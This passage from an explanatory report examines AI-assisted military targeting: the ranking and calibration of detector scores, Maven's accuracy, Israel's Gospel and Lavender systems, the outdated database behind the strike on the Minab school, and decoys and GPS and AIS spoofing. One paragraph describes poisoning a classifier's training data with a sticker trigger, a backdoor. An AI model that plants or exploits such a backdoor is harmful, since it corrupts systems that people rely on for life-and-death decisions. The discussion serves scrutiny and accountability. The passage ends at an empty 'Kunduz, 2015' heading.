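There may still be more alerts than people can examine, so software sorts them. The simplest method is to put the highest scores first, but staffs also care about how much each target matters. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. It gained this ability after Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was added in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

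Ranking by importance can put doubtful objects at the top. Suppose one alert has a 30 per cent chance of being a launcher, which the staff values at 10, and another has a 90 per cent chance of being a fuel truck, which it values at 1. Multiplying probability by value gives 3 for the launcher and 0.9 for the truck, so the launcher ranks first. This order is sensible for deciding where to send a drone but risky for deciding what to strike, because an officer may take a high rank to mean high certainty when the top item is probably not a launcher.

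Longer lists are also harder for people to check. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson found that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 100 officers each spent eight hours a day on review, they would have 48 minutes per target at the old rate and less than 10 at the new one. Manson reports that people are becoming less able to verify and cross-check, although the US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

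Klare cites a White House count that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war against Iran, or about 340 a day. A strike rate isn't strictly comparable to a processing rate. But if a system can process many times more targets than the force can strike, the order of the list strongly influences which ones a commander considers. An object far down the list may get no human attention, even if the detector found it and scored it correctly.

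### When the score is not a probability

An officer who sees "launcher, 0.90" can correctly read it as a 90 per cent chance only if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.90 really are launchers. Engineers can check calibration on test images, but the result depends on what those images contain.

Suppose half the objects in the test set were launchers. A score of 0.90 then means the odds that an object is a launcher are 9 to 1. The starting odds were even, so the object's appearance multiplied them by nine. In the region with 100 launchers among 10,000 objects, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The same appearance raises them to 1 to 11, so an object shown on the screen with a score of 0.90 has about an 8 per cent chance of being a launcher.

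That calculation assumes that launchers and lorries look the same in the field as they did in the test, but often they don't. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings from above. If it were trained on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. The paper also warns that operators can't always see that performance has dropped. Unlike software that crashes, a detector in unfamiliar terrain keeps producing boxes and scores in the usual format. Some of the scores may even be high, because they measure resemblance to the types on the detector's list, and the detector may not check whether what it sees is unfamiliar.

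Maven had this problem in Ukraine. Its training data emphasised deserts, and *Point, click, destroy* reports that its algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Enemy habits can change too. If crews start parking launchers in barns, a detector trained to find them on open ground will miss more of them, and its earlier test results will not show the decline.

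Scores about people have a similar weakness. The Post's sources said in the NZ Herald that frequent changes of phone number and address could raise a person's score in Lavender, an Israeli system that rates residents of Gaza. In peacetime, such changes might distinguish some militants from their neighbours. In October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours, and moving house and borrowing phones would then have become common among civilians too. No public source shows whether the Israeli military adjusted the score for this.

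Another Israeli program estimated how many people remained in an area by counting the phones that connected to a nearby mobile mast. It showed a green light if occupancy was 25 per cent or less, low enough for a commander to consider bombing. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so many people couldn't charge their phones. If 500 of 1,000 residents stayed and half their phones were dead, a simple count would give 250 people and the light would turn green. The power cuts therefore bias the estimate towards treating occupied buildings as empty.

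### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg in early 2024. York (2024), in *NYT*, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also gives the 84 and 60 per cent figures but applies them to objects in general. Neither account includes a false-alarm rate. Without that and the base rate, nobody can calculate what share of Maven's alerts was correct.

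The comparison with soldiers also leaves out how much imagery people and software can each examine. Suppose a day's imagery contains 1,000 tanks and analysts have time to examine a tenth of it. If they spot 84 per cent of the tanks in that tenth, they would find about 84. Software that spots only 60 per cent but searches all the imagery would find about 600, along with an unknown number of false alerts. A detector that is worse than a person on any one image can therefore be useful, provided people have time to check what it flags.

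Other published figures are hard to compare with these. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 per cent for Maven's first algorithm a week after combat trials began. That algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. The later figure of 60 per cent doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the objects and sensors differed and the magazine doesn't define accuracy.

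All these numbers are now out of date, because the developers have had more than two years to change the models. No newer measurement of Maven's accuracy in the field appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the image-analysis part of the programme. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the ways Maven has helped commands, but gives no figure for this. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, the agency's director said that analysts had sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with Maven's help, which is a measure of volume rather than accuracy.

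The agency does test some models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes an accreditation scheme that covers accuracy, reliability and security, and reports that two models had passed, one of them in Maven. By May 2026, the agency was inviting companies to submit their own models for a 90-day validation, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for 'always-on intelligence'* (2026). So the agency has some test results, but outsiders can learn only that a model passed, not how often it makes a particular error, such as missing a launcher in snow.

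### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems are the most disputed, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of the public account of them. One system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, says these include tunnels and other military sites, family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Dwoskin describes the Gospel as a collection of hundreds of algorithms that process intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer then adds it to a bank of targets.

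Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military says the Gospel also reduced civilian casualties, and that critics call this claim unproven at best. The military has not published an error rate for the Gospel that would settle the dispute.

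+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, says that the Israeli army's Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people and judged 90 per cent of them to be linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, only to confirm that the target was a man. That check could not detect when a militant had given his phone to another man, such as his brother.

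In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify every target. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool for finding new terrorists, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or shared its technology. The IDF's claim about verification is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony about what they did, because the claim describes the IDF's rules.

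In later reporting by Dwoskin, sources said that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite Dwoskin's investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?*, concluding that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

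Their second point has better support than their first. In the same investigation, a soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. Longer reviews clearly took place, and several witnesses described very short ones, but nobody outside the military knows how common each was.

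The 10 per cent error rate probably doesn't apply to all 37,000 people Lavender marked. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that the system then marked police officers and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold can't give the error rate at a lower one, where more of the marked people are likely to be civilians. If the 10 per cent rate did apply to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so that would be fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of those who weren't militants, which might look excellent in a test report.

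A person can be wrongly marked for several reasons. The model may misjudge the evidence, for instance when a civilian now has a phone that once belonged to a militant. The training labels may be too broad. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A model could reproduce such labels perfectly and still mark civilians. Commanders may also accept a score so low that many errors are certain, or remove an independent check like the one that raised the share of correct launcher alerts from 31 to 95 per cent. Engineers might reduce the model's errors with better data, but a commander could still lower the threshold to get a longer list.

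RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that other intelligence should corroborate an identification unless the model's certainty is near 100 per cent, and preferably even then. This is sound advice, but commanders can follow it only if they know that the identification came from a model. Dwoskin reports that senior Israeli commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

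### Misses that nobody records

Checking alerts can uncover false ones, but not the targets that the detector missed. In the launcher example, analysts who check every alert will confirm 90 launchers and reject 198 other objects. Nobody looks at the remaining 9,712 objects, so the unit's log lists only the 90 launchers that the detector found and omits the ten it missed. Lavender's sample had the same limitation. It covered people the system had marked, so it provided no information about militants whom the system had rated low.

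Ranking can make this worse by influencing where people look next. Suppose a dry southern valley and a snowy northern one hide the same number of tanks, and a detector finds them at the rates Bloomberg reported, 60 and 30 per cent. After equal searches, the map shows twice as many tanks in the south, so the commander sends twice as many drone flights there. If finds rise in proportion to flights, the next round will show four times as many tanks in the south. If the commander keeps assigning flights this way, the round after that will show eight times as many, even though the valleys still hide equal numbers.

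If engineers then retrain the detector on confirmed finds, most of its new examples will come from the south, and its accuracy in snow may fall further behind. Real staffs also have radio intercepts, patrol reports and their own suspicions, so the effect should be weaker than in this example. No one seems to have published a measurement of how strong it is in a military system.

The way Israel reportedly trained its tool for rating people could add to the problem. Human Rights Watch says Israel used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown. This can work if the known members are typical of all members. But intelligence services are more likely to know about militants who are careless with their phones. A model trained on them will tend to find more careless militants and give disciplined ones low scores, and the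 data contain no labels that would reveal this.

To find missed targets, analysts have to look where the system gave no alert. A random check is the fairest method, but it takes a lot of work when targets are rare. If analysts examined 500 of the 9,712 unflagged objects, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding no launcher. Checking objects just below the threshold takes less work, but it won't find a launcher that scored close to zero. A missile launch sometimes provides a better test, because radar can trace the missile back to its launch point and analysts can look up the score the detector gave that spot the day before.

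Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an experienced analyst had drawn attention to Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel, but she couldn't get a meeting in time with the top commanders of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the unit's focus on AI was a significant reason the attack came as a surprise, because it overemphasised technical findings and made it harder for analysts to raise warnings. They spoke after the attack, and the unit's reorganisation had divided its officers, so their explanation may be partial.

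## When the records behind the picture are out of date

Many of the symbols on a military map come from records that analysts wrote years ago, rather than from detectors that search new images. A naval base or an ammunition depot stays in one place, so an analyst enters it in a database once, and software draws it on the map whenever someone asks for sites of that kind. The record can become wrong if people start using the building for something else and nobody updates it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A US database still listed the school as a military site.

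### How a site stays on the map

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. For the school in Minab, that agency was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East. A former defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, but that once a building is in the database, it may go without another review until a commander considers striking it.

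The technology is old too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a newspaper investigation, reports that the central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so an analyst can record a correction in one of them without changing the list that officers use to develop targets. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

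Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Commanders can request lists of sites by type from it, as Klare describes, so a building recorded as a naval facility can appear on a list of naval targets. The building will also lack the blue outline that Maven puts around schools, unless another source marks it as a school.

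An old entry for a building looks as certain on the map as a new one. When a vehicle goes unreported, tracking software widens its estimate of the error in the vehicle's position with every second. Buildings don't move, so a ten-year-old record can still give a building's position to within a few metres, even if people now use the building for something else. A database can store the date of an entry's last review and warn when it was too long ago, as the Pentagon's reportedly did. But the warning has to stay with the entry when other software copies it, and someone needs time to review the entry again.

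### How quickly records go wrong

Suppose that 2 per cent of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody corrects the entries. After one year, 98 per cent of the entries are still right. After two years it is 98 per cent of 98 per cent, or about 96 per cent. The share that is wrong after ten years is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

or some 180 entries in every 1,000. The table shows how many of 1,000 entries would be wrong at different ages and rates of change, assuming that no site returns to its old use.

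| Sites that change use each year | Wrong after 5 years | Wrong after 10 years | Wrong after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 96 | 182 |
| 2% | 96 | 183 | 332 |
| 5% | 226 | 401 | 642 |

These rates are invented, and the real rate surely differs between kinds of site. A runway rarely becomes anything else, while a barracks or a warehouse is easy to convert. Many changes leave a site military, as when a barracks becomes a depot. At the 2 per cent rate, if one change in five produces a civilian site, 1,000 ten-year-old entries would include about 36 civilian sites.

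An officer can't identify those 36 from a warning about age. If all 1,000 entries are ten years old, they all carry the same warning, and the officer learns that many are probably wrong but not which ones. Someone has to compare each entry with recent evidence. At half an hour per entry, that would take 500 hours, or two and a half days for 25 analysts working eight hours a day. A headquarters could do this in the weeks before a planned attack, but it would be harder if the list were still growing. According to The Washington Post, planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war with Iran.

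*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated some of the Iranian records before the war, starting with mobile and higher-threat sites, but did not finish the rest. This order makes sense for missile launchers, which can drive away within the hour. But it left until last the fixed sites, whose descriptions had had the most time to become wrong.

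### The school in Minab

Satellite images from 2013 show the future school building inside the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the separation work ended in about 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The building's use as a school was also public, because the school had what Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes as a "years-long online presence".

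The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The main entry still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

What happened to the entry over the next seven years is less clear. The Decoder reports that officials reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) similarly writes in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". CNN's sources, however, describe records that nobody had updated in years. Both accounts could be true if reviewers approved the entry without looking for newer evidence. The reviews may then have made matters worse, because a recent approval can make an old description look freshly checked.

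The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. It would date from about 2019, when the walls had been bright for at least a year and an analyst had already spotted the difference, so its age doesn't fully explain the mistake. The description in the database was apparently older than the picture, and nobody compared the two closely enough. Newer images existed, including one from December 2025 that showed dozens of people playing in the schoolyard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting.

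Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry gave the fullest account of what happened next, speaking anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. In late February 2026, they said, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, which left less time to finalize targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

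In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists. With Maven, much of the work took several minutes. That work includes judging how well each proposed target serves the aims of the operation, which is separate from checking what a building is now used for. A Revolutionary Guard naval site would serve the aim of crippling the Guard's navy very well, so if the records still listed the school as one, a quick and competent judgment could move it up the list.

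CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that information about Iranian sites was years old and needed rechecking. LiFO adds that a site with such an alert could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school, Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

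The US military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder, but it isn't known whether Centcom used it for this site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the site, which they attributed to deep staff cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not required. They included mapping the civilians around a target, though the newspaper cautions that this might not have raised doubts about Minab.

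The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian school week. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security counts three. The school may not have been the only mistake of its kind. KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* cites an Associated Press analysis of satellite images, which found that other places struck that day also had features visible from the air that could have identified them as civilian.

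### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 180. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children. The news outlet Drop Site, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156, including at least 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Just Security gives at least 165, including parents. Iranian authorities first gave at least 175, and state media later reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in total. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that the organisation matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, but gives no total of its own.

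The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran had done it, and on 24 June he said of the missile, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Iran has no Tomahawks, and by early March a preliminary military review had found US forces likely responsible. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) at the time that it had not yet established why officers used outdated information or who had failed to verify it.

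An officer from outside Centcom then led a full inquiry and submitted findings to Centcom in April. Cohen reports that Centcom let only a handful of officers see the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers of possible missteps.

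By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not published the report. Its officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might not start for some time even if the bill passes.

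The account of what went wrong therefore rests largely on anonymous sources describing documents the public can't read. Some details conflict. In March, one person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target. Later reports describe a Guard naval facility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. That is hard to reconcile with satellite images, which confirm independently of any official that the school was separate and fenced. Several news organisations with their own sources also report that the target data was out of date. The evidence is thinner for the reported bypassing of warnings and for what staff expected of Maven.

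A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had failed in its duty to use every feasible means to check whether the school was a military target, and judged this worse than negligence. The mission saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, the Los Angeles Times reports. When less was known, Just Security had written that stale data alone would probably not make commanders criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them of the wrong classification. The alerts that CNN later described concerned the age of the records, and no published account says that anyone told the commanders about a school.

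### Maven's part

According to published accounts, the wrong description came from the DIA's data, and officials told reporters early on that an AI tool was unlikely to have caused the error. The dispute is about whether Maven should have caught it. Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

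Both statements could be accurate. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. Software can then meet its contract's requirements while users skip a check they believe it has done. Each side also has a motive for its account, since Palantir wants to protect its product and officials may prefer to share the blame with a supplier.

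If, as CNN reported, the target-development platform displayed warnings about old records, staff didn't need Maven to discover that the records were old. Public reports don't say whether those warnings also appeared in Maven. If they didn't, and staff worked from Maven's list without seeing them, carrying the warnings across to Maven might have prevented the strike. If the commanders who approved the list saw the warnings and overrode them, showing them again on another screen would probably have changed little. The unpublished report may well contain the answer.

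Maven could also have made the error more persuasive. Just Security suggests that such a tool may have passed on the old classification with "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible, since an officer who receives a ranked recommendation with exact coordinates may assume it is based on a good deal of analysis. But nobody who handled the Minab entry has said publicly that this happened. The strike could have occurred without Maven. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list.

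Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, puts the responsibility on the command. According to The Decoder, he sees no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also says that targeting withered as a profession during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. That shortage may be another reason staff might have hoped that software would catch old records.

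### Belgrade, 1999

American forces made a similar mistake long before Maven existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Just Security cites the bombing as an example of relying on old target data, reportedly an outdated map.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. Officers had the right street address but used a poor method to locate it on the map, and picked the embassy's building. The databases that should have revealed the mistake didn't show the embassy there, although it had moved to the site in 1996. An intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

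In Belgrade, planners attached an accurate description of a military target to the wrong building, while in Minab they had the right coordinates for a building whose description was out of date. The reviews failed for much the same reason. Everyone who checked the embassy's location against the databases got the same wrong answer, so their agreement added no evidence. In both cases, someone also had doubts that never reached the people who could have stopped the attack. Old records, disconnected systems and analysts whose doubts go unheard can therefore lead to such a strike without any artificial intelligence.

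The difference in the number of targets matters more. If one target in a hundred has a wrong record that nobody catches, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will, on average, make one mistake every two days. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will make an average of ten on the first day, before anyone has had time to learn from them.

### Checks added after the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, a person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times. They search for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed. Some targeting experts also want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a human,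 The Decoder reports.

Such a check could be much more useful than a warning about age because it can distinguish old records that are likely to be wrong from those that are likely to be right. Suppose it examines the 1,000 ten-year-old entries from the earlier example and flags 80 per cent of the 180 wrong ones and 5 per cent of the 820 right ones. It would flag 144 wrong entries and 41 right ones. An analyst who spent half an hour on each flagged entry would need about 93 hours, instead of 500 hours to examine them all. But 36 wrong entries would remain among the 815 without a flag, and officers might examine unflagged entries less carefully than before because the software had passed them.

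Minab should have been one of the easier cases, since the school had a website and appeared on public maps. A warehouse that now shelters displaced families may not appear on any map, and its roof would look the same from above as before. Comparing records with public sources also works only if the software can reach those sources and the correction gets into the main database, which the analyst's 2019 note never reached. It is unclear from the description of Palantir's new functions whether a flag blocks a target or whether a senior officer in a hurry can approve it anyway.

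## Deception, jamming and lost connections

An enemy can deliberately make the common operational picture wrong at any point between the object and the map. Dummy vehicles can fool a camera. A false satellite-navigation signal can make a ship miscalculate its position and report the wrong one. Someone with access to a detector's training data or a database of known sites can plant errors in either. A jammer can drown out the radio link that carries reports to headquarters.

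Jamming and deception look different on the screen. Suppose a drone is watching three tank battalions by the bridge, and the enemy jams its video link. The video stops, the last report gets older, and the officer on watch knows that something is missing. Now suppose that one battalion slips away at night and leaves inflatable tanks behind. The drone keeps filming, the software keeps updating the track, and the diamonds that mark the three battalions all look current. Nothing on the map gives the officer a reason to doubt the missing battalion's diamond and look for evidence against it.

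A lost link can be hard to notice if the display keeps a unit's last reported position on the map after its reports stop arriving.

### Decoys and corrupted data

In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles, according to a senior Ukrainian official, who had a motive to advertise the success. The strikes suggest that the Russian operators mistook the copies for real launchers. Russia also claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent, which could be because it counted decoys or because it exaggerated.

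Disguise can also hide real equipment. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings made it hard for many image-recognition models to identify it as a plane. A person would probably still recognise it, but only if the software or a colleague had prompted them to look at the image.

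Corruption of training data is harder to document. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a road-sign classifier on data that included stop signs that had a small sticker and were labelled as speed limits. The classifier still did well on ordinary signs, so it would have passed a normal test, but it read most stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. No confirmed case of an enemy doing this to a military detector appears to be public. The evidence for a military threat comes from laboratory results and from arguments such as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, which predicts that adversaries will attack the data behind decision-support systems because militaries increasingly depend on it.

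### Warships that were somewhere else

The best-documented deceptions are in public ship-tracking data. Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over a radio system called AIS (automatic identification system), mainly to avoid collisions. Antennas on shore and in orbit pick up the broadcasts, and websites plot the ships on maps. Some errors are obvious. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch, told Euronews (2021) that some AIS units give flipped coordinates, which put ships in the Himalayas. False positions caused by a manipulated GPS signal are harder to spot, as are simulated tracks that someone fed into the data.

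In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish navy ships apparently on manoeuvres, but the navy confirmed that the positions were false. AIS messages contain much more than a ship's position, and Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how Bergman found a pattern in them that set the false tracks apart from the ships' real ones. A search of a global database for the same pattern found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

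He then compared the tracks of 15 ships from seven countries with satellite images taken at the same time. The images showed no ship wherever the pattern appeared, but always showed one when the same ships broadcast normally. One false track showed the Bruce C. Heezen, a 100-metre American survey ship, sailing through the North Sea into the Baltic. A radar image showed nothing at the ship's reported position, although two fishing trawlers about a third as long were plainly visible nearby.

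This is strong evidence that the 15 tracks were false. The other tracks match the pattern, but many have no image to confirm that they were false. The search would also miss false tracks made with software that left a different pattern. Nobody has established who made the tracks or how they entered the data. Several tracks showed NATO warships inside Russian waters, which suggests a political motive, but two showed Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters.

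BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* reports that the British Ministry of Defence confirmed the manipulation and said it had no "operational impact". The false tracks corrupted public maps, but there is no public evidence that a headquarters acted on them. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed it at the dock in Odessa. A few days later the ship passed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it fired warning shots. A false track that day could have shown the ship much closer to shore than it was.

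Ship operators falsify their own positions too. In late February 2023, Global Fishing Watch found four tankers broadcasting elaborate tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away.

### Interference in the Gulf

Jamming drowns out the faint signals from navigation satellites, so a receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates those signals, so the receiver calculates a false position. Both spread through the Gulf when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The shipping-intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships on the first day (cited in Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 655 ships and 1,735 events up to 3 March. The firms evidently count differently, but both report large-scale interference.

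Much of the GPS interference was easy to spot because ships appeared to be at airports and at a nuclear power plant. *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* (Jacobs) describes hundreds of ships that appeared bunched into near-perfect circles. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports a subtler effect on 10 March, when ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. The tracking service MarineTraffic noticed because the tracks disagreed with the headings that the ships reported. A simple count of ships entering the strait would have been too high.

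The source of the interference is less certain. No government had acknowledged causing it when Jacobs wrote, and analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought the Emirates and Qatar might be responsible as well as Iran. The usual explanation is that armed forces were protecting themselves against drones and satellite-guided missiles, and that merchant ships were affected incidentally.

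Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that the jamming continued and by November was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

Later that month, an Iranian tanker with no track record signalled that it had sailed past the US blockade outside the strait, according to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). Within hours, the monitoring service TankerTrackers said the tanker did not exist, and satellite images showed no ship on that route, according to a less established source, FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). Around the same time, President Trump was threatening to sink any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade.

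### When a second sensor helps

Satellite images exposed the false warships because radar satellites observe the sea surface without using AIS. A second tracking website would not have been a reliable check, since it might have used the same false broadcasts. Similarly, a spoofed ship's electronic chart, AIS broadcast and position report to its owner can all show the same wrong position because they all rely on the same spoofed receiver.

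Maritime authorities in the Gulf therefore told crews to rely more on radar and on what they could see. A ship's radar can measure the distance to a headland without satellites. But the European Union's maritime security centre warned that the disruption had also affected radar and communications.

A second sensor gives less protection against decoys if the same decoys fool both sensors. In the earlier launcher example, an independent second sensor raised the share of correct alerts to 95 per cent. Suppose the enemy now adds 50 dummies that look just like launchers, and the detector flags 45 of them. If the second sensor is another camera, it confirms about 40 of those dummies, along with the same 81 launchers and 4 other objects, so only about 65 per cent of the confirmed alerts are launchers. If the second sensor detects heat and the dummies are cold, it confirms about one dummy, and the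 share falls only to 94 per cent. An enemy who learns this can put heaters in the dummies to fool the heat sensor too.

### Kunduz, 2015

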